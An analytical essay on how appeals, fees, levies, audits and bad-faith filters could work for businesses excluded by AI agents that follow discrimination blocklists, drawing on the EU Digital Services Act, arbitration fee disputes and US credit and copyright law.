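A levy gives the reviewer a steady income that doesn't depend on finding more disputes. But it charges careful and careless companies alike, and a badly designed one can exempt large companies. According to PYMNTS, Meta has complained that loss-making firms avoid the EU fee even if they have vast numbers of users. A levy on agent developers should therefore depend on how many searches their agents run, since a fast-growing developer may have millions of users and no profit.

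The best arrangement is probably for a list provider or developer to pay for each review it loses, and for a levy to pay for the rest. With the two providers above, the levy would cover 155 reviews, or $31,000. The owner would pay nothing, or a small deposit. Companies would still have a financial reason to be accurate, and an innocent owner would not have to risk the full price of a review.

### How claimants can use fees as a weapon

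Many US companies require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. In 2020 Uber Eats waived delivery fees on orders from Black-owned restaurants. According to Public Citizen's *Forced arbitration backfires on Uber*, the law firm Consovoy McCarthy looked for customers who had paid delivery fees on orders from other restaurants and filed more than 31,000 almost identical claims alleging that the policy was racial discrimination.

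Under Uber's terms, these claims went to the non-profit American Arbitration Association (AAA). For each case, the AAA's fee schedule required Uber to pay $500 for filing, $1,400 for case management and $1,500 for the arbitrator. The total of $3,400 was presumably far more than most of the customers had paid for delivery. Across all the claims, the fees came to about $107 million. The AAA reduced the filing fees to about $4.3 million, which Uber paid, but more than $91.6 million in other fees remained.

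Uber sued after the AAA billed it $10,879,400 to manage 7,771 of the cases. In *Uber Tech., Inc. v American Arbitration Assn., Inc* (2021), Justice Robert Reed, a trial judge in New York County, saw some sense in Uber's request for a volume discount but refused to block the bill. Uber had written the contract that banned group claims, and the AAA's published schedule offered no discount. An appeals court agreed.

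The AAA asked for its management fees before it assigned the cases to arbitrators, so Uber faced the cost whether or not the claims had merit. Under California law, a company that doesn't pay such fees within 30 days can lose its right to insist on arbitration and face other penalties. These rules stop companies from blocking claims by refusing to pay, but they also make a large batch of weak claims expensive to resist.

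Companies sometimes settle instead of arbitrating. NICArb's *Uber sues AAA to block 100 million fees in politically motivated arbitration* (2021) reports that in 2019 Uber agreed to pay more than $146 million to settle wage claims by over 60,000 drivers. That is roughly $2,400 a driver, less than the $3,400 in fees Uber faced per case in the later dispute. Fees may not fully explain the settlement, since the drivers' claims may also have been strong.

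Someone who disliked a discrimination list could use the same method. If the three volunteers had to pay for reviews in advance and all 500 businesses on their list appealed, they would owe $100,000 and might close the list even if every entry were true. Under the combined arrangement, they would owe nothing for entries that the reviewer upheld.

The fee should also depend on how many separate questions the reviewer has to answer. The AAA had urged Uber and the law firm to let one person decide the issues all the cases shared. If 500 businesses object to the same default rule, the reviewer can decide once whether an open accusation is enough to exclude a business, and charge once. Only owners who dispute the facts of their own cases would need separate reviews.

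### Exemptions for small companies

EU law generally treats a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Article 19 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by Prighter, exempts small platforms from handling complaints and from out-of-court settlement. A platform that grows too big to qualify gets another 12 months before the duties apply. Very large platforms, which the European Parliament describes as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to comply however few people they employ.

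Like the Digital Services Act, the Platform-to-Business Regulation exempts small companies from running a complaint system. It also exempts them from naming mediators. Both laws still require small platforms to tell a business why they acted. The Act places this duty outside the section that exempts small platforms, and the Regulation makes no exception to it for size.

The table shows what would happen in case C, where the guesthouse is on a blocklist, if agent developers and list providers had the same exemption.

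| Developer | List provider | Who hears "the accusation is false"? | Who hears "your rule is too strict"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The list provider | The developer |
| Large | Small | Nobody, unless the developer has to arrange a review | The developer |
| Small | Large | The list provider | Nobody |
| Small | Small | Nobody | Nobody |

The gap is easiest to close when the developer is large, because it can pay an outside reviewer or stop using the list. When both companies are small, the owner gets a notice and can perhaps sue, but suing would make little sense for a shop losing $60 a month.

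Headcount is also a poor guide to how much harm a software company can do. A developer with 40 employees could run agents for five million people, while one with 60 employees could serve 20,000. If both had a turnover below €10 million, the exemption would cover only the developer with five million users. The number of searches in which a company's rule or list excludes businesses would be a better measure, though it would rely on companies reporting it honestly.

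The EU may extend lighter treatment to bigger companies under some other laws. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission has proposed a category of "small mid-caps", with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Companies near the turnover limit don't need an exemption from hearing appeals, since 500 reviews at $200 each would cost less than 0.1 percent of their turnover.

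The cost of reviews threatens very small developers. Suppose one has $300,000 in annual revenue and loses 300 appeals in a year. At $200 each, the reviews would take a fifth of its revenue. The law could cap its payments at 2 percent of revenue, or $6,000, and cover the rest from the levy. The guesthouse would still get a hearing, which it wouldn't if the law exempted the developer altogether. A developer that loses 300 appeals year after year should lose the cap, because other companies would otherwise keep paying for its carelessness.

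### Making appeals cheaper for small shops

None of these payment rules gives the gift shop's owner more time. A trade association can help when many businesses share a complaint. If 30 shops each lose $60 a month because of one default rule, their combined loss is $1,800 a month, and a successful $1,100 appeal recovers its cost in under three weeks. The Platform-to-Business Regulation lets non-profit associations that represent businesses sue to stop platforms from breaking its rules. These associations must disclose who funds them, and funders such as platforms must not unduly influence their decisions.

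An association is less useful when the dispute is about what happened in one shop. The association's staff weren't there, and other members may not want to pay to defend someone accused of racism. A shop that belongs to no association would also need another way to appeal.

A standard form would help more owners. Appeals Centre Europe asks users to create an account and fill in a short form, available in seven languages, and then asks the platform for the content. A form for avoided businesses could ask for the reference number on the notice, an explanation of what is wrong with the accusation, and one or two documents. The list provider would have to send the reviewer the original complaint. This might cut the owner's work to two hours in a simple case, such as when someone has confused two shops with similar names. Cases where witnesses disagree would still take longer.

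The form saves time only if the provider sends its file, and the many default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe show that companies may not. Under the 30-day limit, developers would stop using an entry whose provider hasn't answered, so the owner wouldn't have to chase a reply.

Automatic review would help owners who never appeal. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that email blocklists periodically review entries that people add by hand. They also describe "no questions asked" removal, in which a list deletes an entry as soon as someone requests it. This works for spam because software can quickly detect new spam and restore the entry. If a discrimination list did the same, it might not restore the entry for a guesthouse that discriminates until its staff had turned away another guest.

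A full review of every entry would also cost too much for very small businesses. Suppose reviews again clear ten innocent businesses for every hundred listed. If those ten are shops that would each lose $60 a month for a year, 100 reviews would save $7,200 but cost $20,000, at $200 each. The same reviews of 100 guesthouses would save $360,000. The harm from wrongly clearing guilty businesses would further weaken the case for reviewing the shops.

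Cheaper checks could still be worthwhile for the shops. Software could compare each entry with the business register and the current version of the newspaper story behind it. If this cost $2 an entry, the provider would spend $200 to check 100 entries. If the checks found three shops that the list had confused with others or whose accusers had withdrawn their claims, those shops would save a total of $2,160 over a year. A person should confirm each error before deleting the entry, but the shop's owner wouldn't have to do anything.

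## Large numbers of appeals and appeals made in bad faith

Automatic checks will catch some simple mistakes, but owners will want to contest many other entries, and some of those owners will be guilty. The number of disputes depends partly on what the rules count as a separate decision.

Suppose one million principals use agents, and each agent skips five firms a week over alleged wrongdoing. If each of those five million weekly decisions required a notice, and one notice in a thousand led to an appeal, reviewers would receive 5,000 appeals a week. At $200 each, the reviews would cost $1 million a week.

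If all the agents follow one blocklist of 3,000 firms, the provider can instead send one notice per entry, or 3,000 in total. Even if every firm appealed, the reviews would have a one-time cost of $600,000. The firms would lose very little information, because a notice for every avoidance would mean an average of 1,667 nearly identical messages per firm each week. If ten developers also each told every firm when their agents started to follow its entry, that would add only 30,000 notices.

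Counting rules and listings is therefore much more practical than counting avoidances, but it misses some firms. An agent may confuse a listed guesthouse with another of a similar name, and the provider won't notify the second guesthouse because it never listed that one. A developer may also tighten its rule, from avoiding firms that have lost in court to avoiding any firm with a complaint against it. Thousands of firms could then lose business without being added to any list, so a rule change should require new notices.

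Cases A and D have no rule or listing to count. In case A, where households make their own choices, the owner depends on the developer's combined notice. In case D, where an old story influenced the model, the owner still has to ask.

### What complaint figures measure

Social media platforms in the EU already send close to one notice per moderation decision. The Digital Services Act requires them to explain each removal or restriction of a post to the affected user, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms also send a record of each decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million of these records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

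So software can produce enormous numbers of notices, but keeping the records good enough to check is harder. Trujillo and colleagues found problems at all eight platforms. X sent almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. A regulator that relied on similar records from agent developers might not learn about a bad rule until innocent guesthouses had lost a month's bookings.

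Far fewer people complain than receive notices, and almost none go to an outside body. The table combines the database count with figures from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the numbers that very large platforms reported.

| Stage, second half of 2025 | Number | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions recorded by eight social media platforms | 630 million | Not applicable |
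| Internal complaints with a reported outcome | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court disputes decided | 7,770 | 85.5% |

The rows don't cover quite the same services, because Maynard includes shops such as Amazon and SHEIN. His figure of 45.3 million excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, because Google didn't report their outcomes. All these figures come from the platforms themselves.

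In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Platforms of all kinds reported more than nine billion decisions in those six months, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, or about five million for every dispute. Over a longer period, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions inside the platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them.

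People are more likely to complain when they think they have a good case, so a reversal rate of 39 percent among contested decisions should not be read as the error rate for all decisions. In Maynard's table, TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the complaints it decided, yet Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* reports that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of the platform's automated decisions.

Both figures could be accurate, but they are hard to reconcile. If 2.4 percent of TikTok's roughly 105 million automated removals were wrong, it made about 2.5 million mistakes, but it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Part of the gap may exist because users also complain about suspended accounts and about posts that TikTok refused to remove. TikTok may also be lenient when it checks its own work.

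Reversal rates also vary too widely to measure accuracy by themselves. SHEIN reversed itself in 93.5 percent of the complaints it decided, and YouTube did so in 9.6 percent. SHEIN may remove products carelessly, or it may restore them whenever a seller objects. Similarly, a blocklist provider with a high reversal rate could have an inaccurate list, or it could be removing anyone who appeals.

The out-of-court figures also include default decisions, so a rise in rulings against platforms doesn't necessarily mean that platforms got worse. Dispute bodies overturned 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, and 85.5 percent of decisions went against platforms in the second half. In June 2025, Appeals Centre Europe began to take disputes over suspended accounts, which produce most of its default decisions in favour of users. Counting those defaults, 88 percent of its rulings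 in the year to March 2026 went against the platform, but it overturned only 35 percent of the few suspension cases it could review.

### Douek's argument for audits

The law professor Evelyn Douek thinks that lawmakers pay too much attention to individual appeals. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticises treating a platform like a court that applies a rule to one post and then hears an appeal. Most of the important choices come earlier, when the company decides what its software should detect, how likely a violation must be before the software removes a post, and how many people to hire for each language.

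Someone who reviews a single post can't see or change those choices. If the software removes posts too readily, restoring one post doesn't stop it from wrongly removing others. The people who appeal are also unrepresentative, so a company that fixed only the problems they raised could neglect people who gave up. Douek would have regulators examine the whole system and give audits more weight.

Her argument applies well to agents that follow a default rule or a blocklist. Suppose an auditor picks 200 entries at random from the list of 3,000 firms, investigates them at $200 each, and finds 30 wrong. The audit costs $40,000, and the auditor can estimate that 15 percent of the list is wrong, with a margin of error of about five points, which would be impossible to estimate from any number of appeals.

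The audit implies that about 450 of the 3,000 entries are wrong, but the auditor has identified only 30 of them. The other 420 or so innocent firms are still on the list. If the guesthouse is one of them, its owner needs someone to review its entry, because an accurate estimate of the error rate won't restore its lost bookings.

Auditors can help some of the 420 by finding a common cause. If 12 of the 30 mistakes come from software that confuses businesses with similar names, the provider can recheck every entry the software made. This would also help gift shops whose owners would never have time to appeal. It wouldn't help a guesthouse listed because one guest lied.

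Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, defends appeals on different grounds in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026). He argues that individual decisions reveal recurring faults when read together. That seems right for finding a fault, since 40 guesthouses complaining about the same newspaper would give a provider an obvious place to start. Appeals are less useful for measuring how common the fault is, and Hughes has an interest in the growth of the appeals system.

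The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms both to handle complaints and to undergo an audit at least once a year. The audits can also test the complaint system itself, which is useful because a company's decisions on appeals are unlikely to reveal that its appeals process works badly. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audit reports and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, with internal complaint handling and protection against misuse among the worst.

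Published audits are still a poor substitute for answering the owner. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the audits and accompanying risk assessments legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and they built an AI search tool to help people use them. Platforms also hire and pay their own auditors. For a discrimination list, it would be safer if the regulator chose the auditor and the auditor chose the sample.

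### When discriminators appeal

An appeals system also has to handle appeals from firms that really do discriminate. Suppose a list has 1,000 firms, 150 of them innocent, and appeals are free. If 80 percent of the innocent firms and 60 percent of the guilty ones appeal, there will be 120 appeals from innocent firms and 510 from guilty ones.

The reviewer clears 90 percent of the innocent firms that appeal and 10 percent of the guilty ones. That amounts to 108 innocent firms and 51 guilty ones, so 32 percent of the firms that win their appeals discriminate. The share is this high, even though the reviewer judges nine cases in ten correctly, because many more guilty firms than innocent ones appeal.

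A refundable deposit might discourage guilty firms more than innocent ones, because guilty firms expect to lose it. In the table, only 60 percent of innocent firms and 30 percent of guilty firms are assumed to appeal when a deposit is required. In the last column, appeals stay free but the reviewer is more accurate, clearing 95 percent of innocent appellants and 5 percent of guilty ones.

| | Free appeals | Deposit | Better review |
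|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by innocent firms | 120 | 90 | 120 |
| Appeals by guilty firms | 510 | 255 | 510 |
| Innocent firms cleared | 108 | 81 | 114 |
| Guilty firms cleared | 51 | about 26 | about 26 |
| Share of cleared firms that discriminate | 32% | 24% | 18% |
| Innocent firms still listed | 42 | 69 | 36 |

The deposit keeps about 25 more guilty firms on the list, but it also keeps 27 more innocent ones there. If those 27 each lose as much as the guesthouse would, $18,000 over six months, they lose $486,000 in total. If each guilty firm turns away two guests a month, the deposit prevents about 306 refusals over the same period, so innocent firms lose about $1,600 for each refusal prevented. Someone who thinks that being turned away because of race is worse than losing $1,600 should prefer the deposit to free appeals with the same reviewer.

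Better review clears as few guilty firms as the deposit does and leaves fewer innocent firms listed, at 36. Compared with the original reviewer, it clears six more innocent firms, saving them a total of $108,000, or about $170 for each of the 630 appeals. Spending up to that much more per review would be worthwhile for the firms alone, without counting the benefit to guests who avoid a refusal.

The example also shows that reversal rates are a bad guide to how many entries are wrong. Fifteen percent of the entries are wrong, but the reviewer reverses 25 percent of those that firms contest. With a deposit, the reversal rate rises to 31 percent, although the list is as accurate as before.

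Some evidence suggests that charging complainants a fee can improve the original decisions. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated disputes over online content. Complainants paid a "not negligible" fee. If they won, the platform refunded it and also paid the dispute body. Platforms made more accurate decisions when this process was available.

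The European Commission's first draft of the Digital Services Act included a similar fee, but the final law allows only a nominal one. Sullivan and colleagues report that all eleven certified dispute bodies are free for users, because users choose the body and one that charges is at a disadvantage. They say that Appeals Centre Europe never collected its €5 fee and that Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. They conclude that the current system rewards quantity over quality. They write from experience with a working group of platforms, which pay for the disputes, and call for more empirical study.

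The experiment is limited evidence for a deposit. The dispute body's rulings were binding in the game, unlike those under the Act, so part of the improvement may have come from players expecting to have to obey them. Players in a laboratory may also behave differently from a guesthouse owner who has just lost a quarter of their bookings.

The size of the deposit matters too. A guilty guesthouse would gain $18,000 over six months if the reviewer wrongly cleared it, and has a 10 percent chance of that, so an appeal is worth $1,800 to it on average. If it loses the deposit *D* in the other 90 percent of cases, appealing stops being worthwhile when

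0.9 × *D* > $1,800,

which means a deposit above $2,000. An innocent guesthouse would lose that deposit only 10 percent of the time, for an expected cost of $200, but its owner might not have $2,000 to spare. The same sum for the gift shop that loses $60 a month gives a deposit of just $40. A flat deposit would therefore be trivial for one business or prohibitive for the other. These amounts leave out the value of the owner's time, which already discourages some weak appeals.

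That discouragement may not last. Software can write a plausible appeal in seconds, and a reputation-management firm could file one for every business on a list. If 95 percent of the innocent firms and 90 percent of the guilty ones appealed, the original reviewer would clear about 128 innocent firms and 77 guilty ones, so discriminators would make up 37 percent of those cleared. The reviewer would also have to decide 908 cases instead of 630.

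### Frivolous appeals, false statements and second attempts

A business appeals in bad faith when it knows the allegation is true and hopes for a delay, an exhausted opponent or a mistaken ruling in its favor. But a guilty business can also appeal in good faith, such as when an owner who was away during the incident believes a clerk who denies everything. A fair filter has to stop bad-faith appeals without punishing owners who are honestly mistaken.

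US credit reporting law lets a credit agency stop investigating a dispute that it reasonably finds frivolous or irrelevant, including one with too little information to investigate. Within five business days, the agency must tell the consumer why and what information is missing. Under a similar rule, if a guesthouse wrote only "we aren't racist", a list provider could ask which part of the accusation was false.

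Many people who file defective appeals are probably just confused. *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner Automattic, records 153 appeals by people who had reported content and classes 144 of them as invalid because they didn't contest a decision on an earlier report. Nearly half of the disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe were also ineligible. A standard form would remove much of the work of handling such appeals without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

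The credit reporting rule does little against a careful liar, who will send a detailed story and plenty of documents. It also makes it easy for a provider to avoid work by calling difficult appeals frivolous. The duty to give reasons helps, since an owner who learns what is missing can send it.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop handling complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and for a reasonable time. Platforms must assess each case separately, considering factors such as the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the total and, where possible, the person's intention. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reported 1.65 million such suspensions. According to Maynard, YouTube made 1.52 million of them.

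YouTube also reversed the smallest share of complaints among the large services in his table. Its users may file unusually many hopeless complaints, or YouTube may be unusually strict both in deciding complaints and in punishing the people who make them. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, so they can't be used to judge whether the filter is fair.

If Article 23 applied to appeals from avoided businesses, it would mostly affect reputation firms and large chains. A guesthouse might appeal only once, which is too few times to show a pattern. Counting every appeal would also harm innocent owners, because a guesthouse wrongly listed by five providers has to appeal five times. The provider should count only appeals that a reviewer finds manifestly unfounded. If it suspends a reputation firm, the firm's clients should still be able to file their own appeals.

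Penalties for lying can apply to even a single dishonest appeal. Under section 512(f) of US copyright law, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice, or in a claim that a takedown was a mistake, can owe damages and legal costs. A similar rule for blocklists could cover both business owners who forge invoices and accusers who invent incidents.

Proving what the person knew is difficult. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a dispute over a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a US appeals court held that the copyright holder had to consider whether the use was lawful before demanding removal. But a holder who sincerely believed the use was unlawful would not be liable, even if that belief was unreasonable. The case began in 2007 and settled in 2018, which is longer than most guesthouse owners or guests could wait.

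A penalty for false statements works best when the statements are about facts that leave records. A reviewer can ask the builder whether an invoice is genuine, but can rarely prove that an owner knew why a clerk refused a room. If the reviewer catches a guilty guesthouse's lie 20 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed $9,000 to outweigh the $1,800 an appeal is worth on average. The penalty deters much less if the owner can't pay it.

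Limits on second appeals are easier to apply. If a new reviewer decides each appeal independently, a guilty firm with a 10 percent chance of winning each time has a 41 percent chance of winning at least once in five appeals (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Even one free second appeal would clear about 46 more guilty firms, along with about 11 of the 12 innocent appellants the original reviewer wrongly rejected.

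The second reviewer should therefore require the firm to present new evidence or identify a specific error in the first decision. Under a comparable rule in credit reporting law, a company that supplied data can refuse a dispute sent directly to it if it has already handled substantially the same one. The limit should apply to the accusation rather than to the firm, since a guesthouse that lost an appeal over a complaint in June may be innocent of a new one in October.

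### Whether agents should keep avoiding a firm during its appeal

If agents had to stop avoiding a business as soon as it appealed, guilty owners would gain even from appeals they were sure to lose. A 30-day pause would be worth $3,000 to a guilty guesthouse, more than the $1,100 cost of an appeal. All 850 firms guilty of discrimination in the example might then appeal. With the original reviewer, 85 of them would win, making up 44 percent of the firms cleared.

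Under US copyright law, when a user contests a takedown, the website generally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues. This suits a record company with lawyers. But if a guesthouse could contest a customer's warning to others in the same way, the customer would have to sue within three weeks or it would be removed.

If agents keep avoiding a business during its appeal, the provider loses nothing by answering slowly. The 30-day limit, after which developers stop using an entry whose provider hasn't answered, is meant to prevent that. But firms that discriminate could exploit the limit by all appealing at once. If three volunteers have ten hours a week each and an appeal takes two hours, they can answer about 64 in 30 days. Of 630 appeals, 566 would go unanswered, and about 458 of those would come from firms that discriminate, which would get their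 agent bookings back without a decision.

The 30-day deadline needs an exception for sudden increases in appeals. A provider that receives far more appeals than usual could send the excess to outside reviewers, and the deadline would stop running once they had the files. A provider that is always late shouldn't get the exception, because innocent firms would then wait indefinitely. The reviewers could start with the appeals that include a document likely to settle the matter.

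Agents could also warn travellers about a disputed accusation instead of leaving the guesthouse out. Travellers who know that there is one complaint, and that the owner denies it, can decide whether to take the risk. If half of the 50 lost guests booked anyway, the guesthouse would lose $1,500 a month during the appeal instead of $3,000. Some guests might still be turned away, but they would have been warned. This seems a good compromise for a single disputed complaint, but it is harder to defend when several people have described the same treatment, because a Black traveller turned away at midnight may have nowhere else to go.

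The warning should be the normal response to weak evidence, whether or not the firm appeals. If owners could get the warning just by appealing, guilty owners would again have a reason to appeal.

### Giving the owner the evidence without naming the customer

An owner can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a legal complaint about YouTube that users often can't tell why the platform suspended an account or removed a post, and so can do little to contest a mistake. For a guesthouse, though, the details an owner needs to answer an accusation may also identify the customer who made it.

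The guesthouse takes about seven bookings a night. If one guest in ten is Black, telling the owner the date of an alleged refusal will usually leave one possible name or none, while giving only the month would leave about 20. A customer who expects the owner to identify her may not complain, and travellers would then get no warning.

But an innocent owner may need the exact date. If the notice had said only "in June", the owner might never have thought of the repairs that closed the guesthouse on 4 June.

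The owner could send the reviewer the whole month's booking log, closure dates and staff rota before learning which night the complaint concerns. The reviewer compares them with the complaint and sees that nobody was staying on 4 June. The customer stays anonymous, and a dishonest owner finds it harder to invent an alibi without knowing the night. This means more paperwork, and the reviewer also has to protect the other guests' details, perhaps by letting the owner black out their names.

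Records won't settle every case. The clerk may have refused the customer because her card failed, and might remember this only if told which guest had complained. The reviewer can first question both sides without passing on names and, if that isn't enough, ask the customer whether the owner may learn the date. She should be free to refuse, but if the owner never had a real chance to answer her accusation, it is too weak to justify excluding the guesthouse by default. The provider could keep the accusation on file in case others describe something similar.

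A reviewer could also gather evidence that doesn't depend on the customer by sending testers to the guesthouse. Fair-housing groups in the United States send pairs of testers who are alike except for race to ask about the same home. If the front desk offered a room to white testers in ten of ten visits and to Black testers in three, the owner could examine the results without learning who first complained. The visits cost far more than $200, so they suit a firm with several complaints or a large share of a town's rooms. Even if the guesthouse treated the testers well, that wouldn't prove that nothing happened in June, especially if the clerk has since left.

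### Who could run the filters

The principal, the developer and the list provider would each see different parts of a bad-faith appeal.

| Task | Principal | Agent developer | List provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort out incomplete appeals | Practical only for large principals | Can match an appeal to its notice | Can match an appeal to its entry |
| Spot repeated or mass appeals | Sees only those sent to it | Sees appeals involving several lists | Sees appeals against its own list |
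| Detect a false statement | Rarely able to | Can check its own search records | Can compare it with the original complaint |
| Protect the complainant | Usually doesn't know who complained | Can avoid receiving the name | Holds the name and must restrict access |

Households can't run any of these filters, and no one could expect a traveller to do more than ignore a dishonest letter. A large principal such as the university can ask for documents and refuse a second appeal that adds nothing new, but it will see too few cases to notice that one reputation firm has sent the same story on behalf of 40 guesthouses.

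The developer is well placed to notice appeals that share the same text, since owners will write to it about many lists. If 40 appeals match, it can tell the list providers, but it shouldn't reject them for that reason, because 40 innocent owners might have used the same template. The developer doesn't need to know the customer's name, and if it never receives the name, its staff can't leak it.

The list provider is best at routine sorting of appeals, since it can see whether an appeal answers the accusation, repeats an earlier one or conflicts with what the customer wrote. It is a poor choice to impose penalties because it could use them to scare firms out of contesting bad entries. The outside reviewer should decide whether an owner lied and whether a provider can stop handling someone's appeals.

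Volunteers could use the same reviewer for anything beyond a standard form. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026), which covers social media disputes, lists disagreements over which decisions are eligible and how platforms share case information among its five main problem areas. This suggests that passing cases between organisations needs detailed rules, so a provider and a reviewer should settle both questions before the first appeal arrives.

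Someone also has to check the appeals that a provider rejects as frivolous, because no reviewer sees them. An auditor could pick 50 of these at random each year and have the reviewer decide them properly. If the reviewer cleared ten of those firms, the provider would have to reopen the rejected appeals that were not in the sample.
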